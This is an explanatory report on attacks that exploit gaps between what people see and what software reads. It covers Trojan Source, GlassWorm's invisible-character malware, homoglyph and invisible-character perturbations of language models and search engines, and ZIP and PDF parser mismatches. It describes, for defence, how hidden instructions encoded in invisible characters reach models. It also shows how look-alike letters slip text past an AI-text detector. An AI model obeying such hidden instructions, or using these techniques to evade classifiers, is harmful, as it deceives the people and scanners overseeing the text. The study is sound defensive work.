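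In most of the PDF cases, the person sees the intended text and the software receives something else. Here the compiler's version determines what the program does, and the person is misled. A language model that receives the characters in the file gets them in the same order as the compiler.

### Two records and one scan

CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws, lists the bidirectional problem as CVE-2021-42574 and a related problem with look-alike letters as CVE-2021-42694. In the look-alike attack, a program contains two functions whose names look the same but use different code points, such as a Latin H and a Cyrillic Н. A programmer who reads a call to one of them cannot tell which will run. The attack worked in ten of the twelve languages, all except Assembly and Solidity. Rust's compiler produced the program but warned that it mixed writing systems.

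The maker of a faulty product normally requests its own CVE entry. That process was little help for a problem spread across most of the industry, so the researchers turned to MITRE, which issues entries as a last resort. MITRE recorded both problems against the Unicode specification, although compiler and editor developers could fix them soonest.

To find out whether anyone had already used the technique, Boucher and Anderson asked the code-hosting site GitHub to search its public commits, or saved sets of changes, for bidirectional controls opened but not closed within a comment or string. The search covered more than a billion commits from January to mid-October 2021. It found 7,444 matching commits, which led to 2,096 different files that were still public.

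Of these results, 98.8% were false alarms. They included controls at the start of file names and faulty strings in real right-to-left languages, and the researchers suspect that programming tools had inserted most of them automatically. The other 1.2% included a test file for a security tool, JavaScript deliberately made hard to read, and programs for disguising file names. Two recipients of the confidential report had also tried the technique in public before the researchers published it. The paper describes no hidden flaw in working software among the results. A separate search of every package ever submitted to Rust's public library found no sign of attacks.

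The check would rarely interrupt anyone, even though 98.8% of its warnings would be false, because it matched only about seven commits in every million. However, a team that writes its comments in Hebrew would see many more warnings than one that writes in English. The search pattern was also based on Java syntax, so it may have missed files in languages that mark comments differently.

### Nineteen organisations and 99 days

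Boucher and Anderson began reporting the problem privately on 25 July 2021 to nineteen companies and organisations responsible for compilers, editors and code-sharing sites, giving them 99 days to prepare fixes. All nineteen confirmed receipt, and nine eventually committed to a fix. Eleven had programmes that pay for reports of security flaws, and five of those paid an average of $2,246.

Some recipients dismissed the report quickly. The researchers found that companies tended to close a case at once if it did not resemble a familiar kind of flaw, and that naming a specific product at risk was more likely to get a response. LayerX met similar refusals four years later with its custom font, which also fell outside the usual categories. The researchers name few of the recipients that declined, but they describe the main public responses:

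| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Stops with an error when the code contains bidirectional controls directly |
| GCC compiler | Warns about misleading controls by default |
| LLVM compiler project | Added a check to a separate code-checking tool, but no compiler warning, because of the effect on speed |
| Java | Declined to change the language, on the grounds that this was a problem for code editors |
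| GitHub | Shows a warning banner and can display the controls |
| Bitbucket | Displays the controls |
| GitLab | Displays the controls and possible look-alike letters |
| Visual Studio Code | Displays the controls and possible look-alike letters by default |
| Emacs editor | Highlights controls that look malicious |

The Java team's position has some merit, because the compiler follows the language's rules correctly and the misleading version exists only on the screen. Others argued that programmers already have tools, called linters, for finding suspicious code, and that extra checks slow down compilers. But a warning in one editor protects only the people who use that editor, whereas nearly everyone who uses C code has to compile it. Boucher and Anderson also point out that most C compilers already warn about valid code if it uses one old, unsafe function.

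### The compiler rule and right-to-left languages

The simplest defence is for compilers to reject source code that contains any bidirectional control. A program that needs to print one could still represent it with an escape sequence, a visible code that stands for the character. Rejecting the controls would block the published examples, but it would also stop programmers from using the controls to make Hebrew or Arabic comments readable.

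Boucher and Anderson therefore prefer a narrower rule. If a comment or string contains a control character that changes text direction, it must also contain the one that ends the change. An Arabic comment can then display correctly without reordering the code around it on screen. They want compilers to apply this rule by default and relax it only when a programmer asks. Until then, companies can run the same check before building their software, and editors and code-sharing sites can make the control characters visible.

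Leroy and Davis give examples that this rule would miss. In one, a string that looks empty contains a right-to-left mark, an invisible character that has no matching end character, so the program prints a different error message from the one it appears to print. Another example contains no invisible characters, so even a complete ban on bidirectional controls would not prevent it. A loop in the language Ada appears to go through the Hebrew alphabet from the first letter to the last, but in the file the last letter comes first. Ada treats such a range as empty, so the loop never runs.

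The same reordering affects honest programmers. If a developer translates an English error message into Hebrew, an ordinary text display can split the string in two and show the values that follow it in the wrong order. The controls can fix this, so banning them would take that fix away from the people who most often have the problem.

The Unicode Consortium began work on its guidance in 2021, when it set up a group on source code. *Seeking comments on a newly proposed Unicode TS* (Honermann, 2022) presented the first draft to the developers of C++. The January 2024 version, edited by Leroy and Davis, advises against prohibiting bidirectional controls and makes display the main remedy. A code editor should divide each line into its parts, such as names, numbers, punctuation marks and the contents of comments. It should then arrange the parts in one fixed direction and apply the bidirectional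 rules only within each part. This keeps a Hebrew comment readable and prevents anything inside it from changing where the code beside it appears. Microsoft's Visual Studio and Visual Studio Code already display code in nearly this way.

Code also appears in emails, error messages and other places that display it without regard to its structure. For these, Leroy and Davis recommend that programming languages allow invisible direction marks between the parts of a line, where they don't affect the program. A tool can then remove unnecessary marks and insert the ones that make the code look right as plain text. A project could require this conversion for every contribution to guard against deception.

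Leroy and Davis apply the same principle to look-alike letters. They recommend a warning when two different names in the same program look alike. Highlighting every Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one would cover a Russian program in warnings. Its programmers would turn them off and lose protection from a mistake they are especially likely to make, typing part of a name with the wrong keyboard layout.

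They also cover disagreements about where a line ends. Some editors start a new line at a character that the compiler does not treat as a line ending. If the first line is a comment, the compiler reads a safety check that appears on the second line as part of that comment, so the check never runs. Editors and compilers should therefore recognise the same line endings. All of this guidance is voluntary, because software can conform to the Unicode Standard without following it.

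### GlassWorm and variation selectors

Boucher and Anderson also tried putting invisible characters in function names, but nearly all the compilers flagged them, and the researchers considered the method unlikely to work in practice. The GlassWorm malware instead puts invisible characters inside strings, where programming languages allow almost any character.

GlassWorm uses variation selectors, which are characters that request a particular form of the character before them, such as a mathematical symbol with a slanted line instead of a level one. If the preceding character has no such form, the selector usually has no visible effect. The attackers encoded a malicious program as a long series of selectors in a string that looked empty. A short piece of visible code decoded the string and ran the program.

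| | Trojan Source | GlassWorm |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Bidirectional controls | Variation selectors |
| Normal use | Setting the direction of mixed text | Choosing a form of a character |
| What a reviewer sees | The whole program, with parts in a different order | An empty string and the code that processes it |
| Where the harmful instructions are | In visible characters | In the invisible characters |

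The warnings introduced after 2021 flag names that resemble each other and characters that change the direction of text. Variation selectors do not create lookalike names or change text direction. The proposed compiler rule checks that each direction control is matched by the one that ends it, but variation selectors do not come in pairs. Even a perfect implementation of the Trojan Source defences would therefore have accepted GlassWorm's strings.

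Unicode's guidance covered these characters. In January 2024, Leroy and Davis recommended that editors offer an option to show invisible characters, and they named Visual Studio Code as an editor that draws an outline around text containing a variation selector. *Glassworm Is Back* (Makari, 2026), a report from the security company Aikido, still describes the hidden strings as blank in virtually every editor and code-review tool. The outline may be easy to miss around an empty string. It also appears only if someone opens the file in an editor that supports it, and most people who install an add-on never read its code.

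A reviewer who knows what to look for can also spot code that processes a seemingly empty string and runs the result, which there is normally no reason to do. An automated check could count consecutive selectors, since legitimate text uses them one at a time, after the characters they modify, while GlassWorm's strings contain thousands in a row. This check should cause few false alarms, but it would not detect malware that hides its code another way.

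### From October 2025 to the takedown and after

The security company Aikido first found malicious packages with invisible characters in March 2025 on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Makari traces the technique from those packages to the later attacks. Another security company, Koi Security, gave GlassWorm its name. It reported in October 2025 that attackers had tampered with Visual Studio Code extensions, which are add-ons that provide features such as formatting or colour themes.

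The attack began on 17 October with seven extensions on Open VSX, an open-source alternative to Microsoft's extension marketplace. A day later, ten extensions were delivering the malware, according to SecurityWeek's *Supply Chain Attack Targets VS Code Extensions With 'GlassWorm' Malware*, although two developers had already released clean versions of theirs. Koi found another infected extension in Microsoft's marketplace on 19 October. The malware stole passwords and access keys for code-sharing services and used them to infect more packages. It also targeted 49 cryptocurrency add-ons. Extensions update automatically, so developers who had installed a safe version received the malicious one without doing anything. Techzine reported that Open VSX responded by scanning extensions at publication.

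By the end of October the attackers had moved on to GitHub, and a much larger wave followed in March 2026. Makari dates the changes on GitHub to between 3 and 9 March. Two npm packages and another Visual Studio Code extension followed on 12 March. The attackers hid the malicious code among plausible small changes, such as corrections to documentation and new version numbers, written in the style of each project. Makari suspects that they used AI to write these changes, because writing so many by hand would have taken too long, but says they may have reused earlier changes instead.

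OpenSourceMalware's *GlassWorm Invades GitHub, NPM, VS Code, and Python* connected these attacks with two others that security companies had reported separately. All used the same address on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger where the attackers left the location of their servers. The attacks also shared several servers.

On 26 May 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, with Google and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation, cut off all four channels the attackers used to send instructions to infected computers. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) explains that closing only one would have let the attackers recover through the others. SecurityWeek's *GlassWorm Botnet Disrupted* gives the same account. The operation stopped new instructions, but owners of infected computers and projects still had to find and remove the malicious code.

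Reports of related malware continued. In October 2026, *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) described two malicious colour themes for Visual Studio Code from a group of extensions linked to GlassWorm. They had thousands of installs across Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX.

### Why the counts differ

Published figures for GlassWorm range from seven extensions to more than 35,800 installs, largely because they count different things. The lowest figure comes from iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions*, which covers the first day.

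| Source | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| iTnews | 7 extensions, over 10,700 downloads | Open VSX on 17 October 2025 |
| SecurityWeek | Over 35,800 installs | Infected extensions found in the first few days |
| Makari | At least 151 repositories | GitHub projects that matched a search for the visible part of the malware in March 2026 |
| OpenSourceMalware | At least 433 items | Repositories, packages and extensions from several reports |
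| CrowdStrike | More than 300 repositories | GitHub projects altered with stolen passwords or keys |

The two figures from October 2025 are probably compatible, since the higher one includes extensions that Koi found later. Neither is a count of infected people, because one developer can install several extensions or the same one on two computers.

OpenSourceMalware's total consists of more than 200 Python repositories, 151 JavaScript and TypeScript repositories, 72 extensions and at least ten npm packages. The repositories add up to about 351, which fits CrowdStrike's figure of more than 300, although CrowdStrike gives no breakdown. About 80 of the items in OpenSourceMalware's table are extensions or packages, although the report's subtitle refers to more than 430 GitHub projects. Makari's count of 151 is a minimum, because the owners had deleted many affected repositories before the search.

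Not all of these cases involved a difference between what people and computers read. The attackers disguised the Python code with ordinary encoding, which appears on screen as a long block of meaningless characters. Reviewers can see this block, even if they can't understand it. Without the Python repositories, OpenSourceMalware's total falls to about 233. Even that may be too high, because the report describes the hidden characters in only one of the 72 extensions.

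## Invisible and look-alike characters in text read by models and search engines

Two strings that look the same on a screen can be different inputs to a language model or a search engine, because these systems process code points rather than shapes. This can happen even in plain text, with an ordinary font and an extractor that copies every character correctly. The causes include look-alike letters, characters with no visible shape, and bidirectional controls, which made reviewers see different programs from the ones compilers processed.

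### From characters to numbered tokens

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. For each number, the model has a set of values learned from the places where that token appeared in its training data.

A common word such as "the" is usually one token. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) shows that inserting an invisible character after each letter turns the word into six tokens, three for the letters and three for the invisible characters. The word looks the same to a person, but the model receives a sequence that was rare in its training data.

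Look-alike letters, or homoglyphs, have a similar effect. The tokenizer's vocabulary has no entry for an English word with a Cyrillic letter in it, so the tokenizer breaks the word into unfamiliar pieces. Older systems could replace the whole word with a single marker for unknown text. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021), the study that led to *Trojan Source*, reports that Google Translate in 2021 correctly rendered "paypal" in Russian as "PayPal", but returned the Russian word for "father" when a Cyrillic а replaced the Latin a.

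### Bad Characters: four kinds of change

Boucher and colleagues sorted the changes into four classes:

| Class | What a person sees | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | An ordinary word | The word with an extra character inside it |
| Look-alikes | An ordinary word | A rare or unknown word |
| Reordering | "Send money to account 1234" | The same sentence with the number 4321 and direction controls |
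| Deletions | An ordinary word | The word with an extra letter and a backspace character |

A translation system translated the reordered sentence into French and gave the account number as 4321. Deletions are the least practical of the four, because most programs don't copy deleted text to the clipboard.

The researchers tested five open-source models and three commercial services: Google Translate, Microsoft's translation service and Google's Perspective, which detects abusive comments. The open-source models translated text, detected abuse, judged whether one sentence contradicted another, found names and classified emotions. For each sentence, a search program tried up to five changes in different places and kept the most damaging version it found. Boucher (2024) explains in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* that the published scores are averages over these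 versions, so they measure what an attacker with many attempts can do. A stray invisible character in copied text would usually do less harm.

Boucher and colleagues concluded that one change could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance and that three could make most models useless. They illustrated the loss with the sentence "And I think about my father." The scores use BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a human one:

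| Invisible characters | BLEU score | Approximate meaning of the French translation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | And I think about my father |
| 1 | 19.3 | And I think it's the end of the line for my father |
| 2 | 12.4 | I think that worry about my body fat worries her |
| 3 | 1.9 | One person's soul must not be confused with another's |

The first two mistakes seem to result from invisible characters splitting words. One split "about" into "a" and "bout", which is French for "end", and another split "father" into "fat" and "her". The score fell further in this example than it could for most sentences, because few translations start with a perfect score.

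In 2021, look-alikes, reordering and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's abuse detector by up to 75%. With five changes to the text, an attacker could also choose which wrong answer a model gave, with success rates of up to 80% for models that identify contradictions, 90% for names and 79% for emotions. Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's detector or on the models for names and emotions. The researchers think that either these models' tokenizers, which convert text into model input, ignored the characters or the training data had included them.

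### Hiding a page and promoting it

A search engine can miss a page if the page and the query use different code points for the same visible word. *Bad Characters* reported that a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, while the same phrase with 250 invisible characters returned none.

*Boosting Big Brother* (Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two effects. Hiding keeps an altered page out of the results for an ordinary query. A dishonest company could use it to keep analysts' search tools from finding bad news in a financial filing. Promotion, which the paper calls surfacing, brings the page into the first results for a query with the same alteration. It works only if somebody sends the altered query, for example by copying a drug's name from a social media post and pasting it into the search box. Retyping the name would remove the alteration.

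The researchers published 100 articles from Simple Wikipedia, an encyclopedia in basic English, in one ordinary and seven altered versions. They asked Google and Bing to index the pages, but after a year Google had still not indexed some of them, and Bing had indexed fewer than Google. They also tested Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine, on all of the encyclopedia's roughly 224,000 articles.

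The table omits deletions, which leave visible traces in most browsers. The hiding columns show how much more often an ordinary query missed the altered page than the unaltered one. The promotion columns compare how often an altered query found its matching page with how often an ordinary query found the unaltered page. All figures are differences in percentage points, so a promotion figure near zero means the altered query worked about as well as an ordinary one.

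| Alteration | Google: hiding | Google: promotion | Bing: hiding | Bing: promotion | Elasticsearch: hiding | Elasticsearch: promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 100 | +6 | 98 | −11 | 99 | −98 |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1 | +6 | 98 | −5 | 99 | +1 |
| Zero-width joiner | 2 | −5 | 98 | −25 | 99 | +1 |
| Look-alikes | 100 | +58 | 98 | −27 | 99 | +1 |
| Reordering | 100 | +59 | 77 | +2 | 99 | +1 |

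In Elasticsearch, the zero-width space hid nearly every page but promoted almost none, because the search engine ignored the character in queries and so treated a query containing it as an ordinary one.

Google seems to have ignored both joiners and treated those pages as duplicates of the ordinary ones. It showed only one of the duplicates, which made the ordinary page harder to find too, so the gains of 58 and 59 points are partly due to a low baseline. Bing's promotion figures are less reliable because it had indexed so few pages.

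Researchers added invisible and look-alike characters to 100 ordinary questions and used them to search the open web. Adding nine direction-control characters replaced nearly all of Google's usual results, while adding nine joiners replaced almost none. Some altered queries found pages whose text had been accidentally corrupted, including a NASA PDF that appeared in Bing's results for 59 different questions.

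Google's and Microsoft's search chatbots were also vulnerable. Look-alikes and reordering changed at least 93% of the sources the chatbots cited, and zero-width characters changed between 18% and 37%. In another test, Grammarly's plagiarism checker missed all 50 altered quotations, although Boucher notes that some plagiarism software has looked for homoglyphs since at least 2020. The researchers warned the search companies before publication, so these figures describe the services only as they were in 2023.

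### GPT models and altered source code

In December 2024, Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, tested three GPT models on 300 short JavaScript programs. They gave each model a program and a description, and asked whether the two matched. The correct answer was always "Yes", and all three models gave it every time for unaltered code. The results were very different when the researchers altered a fifth of the text:

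| Model | Reordering | Invisible characters | Deletions | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 73% | 66% | 60% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 46% | 66% | 35% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The look-alike figures are not directly comparable with the rest, because the researchers altered a fifth of the letters that had a suitable look-alike and so changed fewer characters.

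The GPT-3.5 models generally became less accurate as the researchers altered more of the code, while GPT-4o answered "No" almost every time at every level of alteration. This makes GPT-4o, the newest model, appear to be by far the worst. Wen and colleagues think it was detecting the unusual characters and refusing to approve the code, though one-word answers can't confirm this. "No" is also defensible, since most of the altered programs would not run as stored.

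The test never paired a program with a wrong description, so a model that always output "Yes" would have had a perfect score on the clean code. The older models' higher scores therefore don't prove that they understood the altered programs.

### What newer models can read

By 2025 some large models could read text with far more interference than had ruined the translations in *Bad Characters*. Zhuo and colleagues put invisible variation selectors after every character of school mathematics problems and measured the share that each model solved:

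| Model | Clean text | One after each character | Three after each character |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 57.5% | 2.2% |

Meta's Llama models could hardly solve the altered problems, and within each family larger models did better. These results are only loosely comparable with those from 2021, because the tasks differ and the earlier researchers searched for the positions where the characters did the most damage. They still show that a few invisible characters no longer make every text model useless.

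Zhuo and colleagues also tested whether the remaining errors came from the added characters or from the broken words. When they split clean text into single characters without adding anything, Qwen3-32B still solved 93.0% of the problems, down from 95.6%. For large models, then, most of the harm came from the added characters. Telling Qwen3-30B to remove the noise before solving the problems raised its score from 57.5% to 72.8%.

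A model can also restore the wrong text. Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) found in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* that ChatGPT and Gemini could answer a well-known textbook question even with nearly all its characters substituted. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised the question. But when a look-alike replaced the 7 in a question about 7x, ChatGPT answered the familiar question about x instead. Its conclusion happened to be true for both questions. In an invoice, a missing digit would change the amount, and a fluent answer would give no sign of the error.

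Invisible characters can also carry a whole message. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) hid instructions in trivia questions and collected 8,308 answers from GPT-5.2, GPT-4o mini and three Claude models. Without tools or an explanation of the encoding, the models followed the hidden instruction in at most 1.1% of trials. When they could run programs, the rate was between 0% and 11%, and when they also had decoding instructions, some combinations reached 98% to 100%. Graves put the decoding instructions in the system prompt, which someone who controls only a document normally couldn't do, so the high figures show only that the models can decode such text when given tools and told how.

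The older results still hold for some small classifiers. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of AI-written text based on RoBERTa, the model *Bad Characters* had used for contradictions. Look-alikes in 5% of positions, about 15 characters per text, let 13% of the samples past the detector. At 20%, the detection rate fell from 100% to 59%, and further substitutions made almost no difference. A small classifier that screens messages for a large model could therefore fail on text the large model can read.

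### Unicode normalisation

Unicode often provides more than one way to write the same character. The letter é can be a single code point, or an e followed by a separate accent. Normalisation converts these alternatives to one form, so a search for "café" finds both spellings.

*Data interference* (2025) describes the two kinds of equivalence behind it. Canonical equivalence covers different encodings of the same character, and compatibility equivalence also covers characters with a related meaning but a different form. Each can produce combined or separated characters, which gives four standard forms. Canonical normalisation is fairly safe, but compatibility normalisation can change what a text means:

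| Text | After canonical normalisation | After compatibility normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| é in either encoding | One encoding of é | One encoding of é |
| 5² | 5² | 52 |
| A Cyrillic а in an English word | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A zero-width space in a word | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Neither kind corrects the Cyrillic letter, because Latin a and Cyrillic а are different letters, not two encodings of one. A separate table could map look-alikes to a common letter, and Unicode publishes lists that help with this. But applying such a table everywhere would turn the Russian word сор ("litter") into the English word "cop". Flagging only words that mix alphabets avoids this but would miss a word made entirely of look-alikes.

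### Removing invisible characters

Deleting every invisible character would stop many of the published examples, but some languages need them. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner to stop neighbouring letters from joining. Without it, the word نامه‌ای, "a letter", becomes نامهای, "names". The Sinhala spelling of "Sri" in Sri Lanka contains a zero-width joiner, and without it the letters take the wrong form. Khmer, which does not put ordinary spaces between words, can use zero-width spaces to mark where a line may break.

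Emoji also depend on invisible characters. The polar bear emoji is a bear, a zero-width joiner and a snowflake, followed by a variation selector, so removing the joiner leaves a bear next to a snowflake. Variation selectors also choose between a coloured heart and a plain one, and in Japanese they can record the exact form of a character in a person's name.

Graves therefore recommends filtering the patterns that carry hidden messages instead of whole categories of characters. Which characters are invisible also depends on the software. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), which uses invisible marks to trace training data, tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. It classed 130 as invisible but warned that some might be visible in other programs.

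Direction controls need different treatment, because deleting them leaves the characters in their stored order. In the bank example, the model would still receive 4321. *Bad Characters* suggests rearranging the text to match the display. A program that does this has to distinguish a forced change of direction from normal right-to-left writing, because copying the display from left to right would reverse every Hebrew word.

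### Reading the displayed text with OCR

OCR avoids most of these decisions because it starts from the displayed shapes. In 2021, Boucher and colleagues drew their 500 altered translation sentences as images, read them with OCR and translated the result. This stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletions, and most of those that used look-alikes.

OCR lowered the BLEU score on unaltered sentences by 6.2%, because it misread some of them. The researchers had tuned the OCR program to the one font they used, so a service that receives many fonts and languages could see a larger drop. OCR also has to guess which alphabet a lone а belongs to, and it discards any invisible character that doesn't affect the display, including the zero-width spaces in Khmer. OCR can be attacked too, and Boucher's thesis lists another paper by the same group on text that misleads OCR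 and vision models.

*Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, the paper's online summary, warns that a defence for English may not suit a multilingual search engine. A search engine has one advantage over a translator, because it can clean a separate copy of the text for matching and show users the original. If cleaning makes the Persian words for "a letter" and "names" identical, the search engine's user gets some irrelevant results, but a translator that works from the cleaned copy could produce the wrong word.

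## Polyglot files, archives and AI model files: when the scanner and the loader disagree

A security scanner protects a computer only if it reads the same content as the program that later opens the file. A polyglot is a file that is valid in two or more formats, so the scanner may read it as one format and the program as another. Even when both use the same format, they can read different contents, as has happened with PDFs, ZIP archives and AI model files.

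### How one file can be valid in two formats

A file's extension, such as .pdf, is part of its name and anyone can change it, so many programs identify the format from the bytes instead. Files in many formats start with a fixed series of bytes. A ZIP archive has its index at the end, where ZIP readers normally look first. Files can often contain unrelated data too, because the format allows comments or because readers ignore what they don't need.

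A single file can therefore contain both a PDF document and a ZIP archive. A PDF reader finds the PDF marker near the start, displays the document and ignores the archive. A ZIP reader finds the index at the end, lists the archived files and ignores the document. If an upload service identifies the file as a PDF, its language model receives the document's text but not the archived files.

Some combined files have ordinary uses. Larson's white paper from the Python Software Foundation, *Slippery ZIPs and Sticky Tar-Pits* (2025), describes programs that keep their data in a ZIP archive attached to the end of the program file. Self-extracting archives work this way too. A general ban on data outside the archive would break these programs.

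### Polyglots in real attacks

Malware scanners usually identify a file's format first and then run only the checks for that format, because running every check on every file would be slow. If a scanner identifies a polyglot as an image, it may never check it for a program. In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier test in which four commercial security products missed all 199 malicious files that were both JPEG images and Java programs. They suspect that the products treated the files as images, though the products' internal workings are not public.

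The researchers, most of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also looked for polyglots in real attacks. They searched public reports on cyberattacks between November 2022 and January 2023, found 15 attacks that used polyglots, and obtained 30 sample files. The true number is probably higher, because reports often describe such files without calling them polyglots.

In one case, attackers used a polyglot file to spread IcedID, malware that steals banking details and was among the most widespread of 2022. Victims received an email attachment containing a file that was both a Windows help document and a script. It opened as a harmless help window, but in the background it passed itself to another Windows program, which ran it as a script and started the malware.

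The North Korean group Lazarus used a polyglot in 2021. Its victims opened a Word document with a malicious macro, a small program inside the document. The macro created a file that was both a bitmap image and a script, then ran it as a script, which installed software for controlling the computer remotely. An image viewer would only have displayed a picture. In both attacks, the malicious part ran only because something opened the file in its second format.

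### Detecting polyglots and removing the second format

Koch and colleagues trained a detector, PolyConv, on about 1.15 million harmless polyglots and 25,192 ordinary files. They built the polyglots to resemble those in the attacks, with 32 combinations of formats. They tested PolyConv and five existing tools on another 213,109 polyglots and 9,975 ordinary files. The results use the F1 score, which combines the share of polyglots that a tool detects with the share of its detections that are correct:

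| Task | PolyConv | Best existing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise that a file is a polyglot | 99.20% | 93.32% |
| Name all the formats in a file | 99.47% | 83.74% |

The existing tools lost points on the first task mainly because they missed polyglots. However, about 96% of the test files were polyglots, so a program that called every file a polyglot would have scored about 97.7%, more than any existing tool. An email service receives almost entirely ordinary files, so the rate of false alarms matters much more there than it does in this score.

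The test set also covered only 13 formats, and PDF was not among them, so the results don't show how well PolyConv would recognise a PDF that is also a ZIP archive. The researchers warn that PolyConv could miss a second format in a file too large for it to process in full.

For images, they propose removing the second format instead of detecting it. Their program ImSan opens an image, keeps only the data needed to display it and saves that as a new file. It worked on all 392 polyglots in a random sample, though the true failure rate could still be up to about 0.8%. This is practical for a website that accepts only photographs, although it also removes information such as the date a photograph was taken. It would be much harder to apply to PDFs, because a legitimate PDF can contain forms, links and scripts.

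### The scripts that PDF malware detectors missed

A scanner that correctly identifies a file as a PDF may still miss content that the user's PDF viewer will find. PDFs can contain JavaScript, and Adobe Reader runs some of it as soon as a document opens. Attackers have used such scripts to exploit faults in Reader, so many malware detectors extract the scripts from a PDF and judge whether they are dangerous.

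*Extract Me If You Can* (Carmony, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) compared the scripts that detection tools extracted from PDFs with the ones that Adobe Reader ran. The researchers could not rely on the PDF standard to determine the correct scripts, because parts of it are vague and Reader departs from it to open faulty files. They therefore modified Reader itself to make a "reference extractor".

To do this, they had to find the relevant places in a program with more than 90,000 functions. They recorded Reader's activity as it opened PDFs with scripts, PDFs without scripts, and files too damaged to open. By comparing the recordings, they found where Reader passes a script on to run, where it finishes opening a document, and where it gives up on a damaged one. The modified Reader saved a copy of each script at the first place and stopped at either of the other two. Because the scripts ran, the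 researchers used a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and restored it to a clean state before each file.

They collected 163,306 PDFs from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, in February 2015. The extractor based on Reader 11 found scripts in 4,704 of them. The researchers counted 1,443 of these as malicious because at least 15 antivirus programs had flagged them. Four existing tools found no script in many of the same files:

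| Tool | Missed, of all 4,704 files | Missed, of 1,443 malicious files |
|---|---|---|
| libpdfjs | 435 (9%) | 429 (30%) |
| jsunpack-n | 151 (3%) | 11 (1%) |
| Origami | 514 (11%) | 434 (30%) |
| PDFiD | 800 (17%) | 423 (29%) |

On average, the tools missed 10% of all the files and 22% of the malicious ones. Three tools missed nearly a third of the malicious files, but jsunpack-n missed hardly any, apparently because its developers had dealt with many of the tricks attackers used. Many of the missed malicious files seemed designed to confuse parsers, so attackers already knew about some of these weaknesses.

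Some failures came from bugs or unsupported features, and others from shortcuts that seemed reasonable. For example, an update added to the end of a PDF can remove its encryption but leave the old encryption settings in the file, unused. Two of the tools searched the whole file for encryption settings and applied any they found, so they "decrypted" text that was already readable and turned it into nonsense.

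Carmony and colleagues tested how far an attacker could take this. They started with a malicious PDF that 30 of 55 scanners on VirusTotal detected, then combined several PDF features that parsers handled badly until none of 57 scanners detected the file. The attack still worked in Adobe Reader.

The researchers then used their extractor to improve an existing detector, PJScan, which normally relied on libpdfjs:

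| Source of the scripts | Malicious files detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| libpdfjs | 68% | 0.18% |
| Modified Reader 9.5 | 96% | 0.32% |
| Modified Reader 11 | 94% | 0.20% |

Most of the gain came from giving PJScan more scripts to classify. libpdfjs had found scripts in only 70% of the malicious files, so the original detector could hardly have caught more than that. The comparison slightly favours the modified versions, because the researchers left out files that Reader could not open. This also gave PJScan cleaner training data.

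The reference extractor took almost four seconds per file, compared with 0.05 seconds for libpdfjs, mostly because of the virtual machine. It also found only scripts that ran automatically. Of the ten malicious files in which it found nothing, nine had scripts that ran only after the user did something.

Even different versions of Adobe Reader produced different results. Versions 9.5 and 11 together ran scripts from 4,725 of the files, including 328 files whose scripts ran only in version 11 and 21 whose scripts ran only in version 9.5. The newer version supported some additional features and had dropped some old ones. Carmony and colleagues therefore recommend their method for organisations that know which version their staff use, whereas a public website cannot know which viewer its visitors will use.

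### The two lists in a ZIP archive

A ZIP archive lists its contents twice. Each file has a header immediately before its data, with the file's name and size. An index at the end of the archive, called the central directory, repeats this information and records where each file starts.

The ZIP format dates from 1989, when a large archive might fill several floppy disks. With an index at the end, a program could add a file without rewriting the whole archive. It could also remove a file by deleting its entry from the index and leaving the data where it was. Suppose an archive contains two reports and someone removes the draft in this way:

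| Part of the archive | Files listed |
|---|---|
| Headers before each file | final.txt, draft.txt |
| Central directory | final.txt |

A program that starts from the central directory extracts one file, while a program that reads from the beginning and ignores the directory extracts two. Larson describes leaving a file out of the directory as a kind of deletion that ZIP supports. Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers, interprets the specification to mean that an archive with such a leftover file is invalid. Either list can also contain the same name twice, and the specification doesn't settle which file a program should use.

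A program that reads an archive from the beginning can start unpacking it before the download finishes. Astral's uv, a popular Python package installer, did this for speed. The standard installer, pip, uses Python's ZIP library, which starts from the central directory. In August 2025, Astral disclosed that an attacker could have made a package that installed harmless files with one installer and malicious files with the other. A security scanner that read the archive as pip did could have approved the package and missed files that uv would install.

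The two programs also located the central directory differently. The archive records the directory's position as a distance, but the specification does not make clear where to measure from. uv measured from the start of the file, and Python's library measured relative to the record at the end. In an unusual archive, they could find different directories.

Checking the package's hash, a short code calculated from its bytes, would not have helped. Installers compare hashes to confirm that a download is identical to the published file. Here the two would have matched, but different programs can still extract different files from identical archives. Larson describes an alternative from the Go programming language, which calculates the hash from the extracted files, but this has the same weakness if only one program does the extracting.

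Astral fixed uv in version 0.8.6, which compares the two lists and rejects archives with dangerous inconsistencies. Two researchers, one at Google and one at Netflix, had reported the problem.

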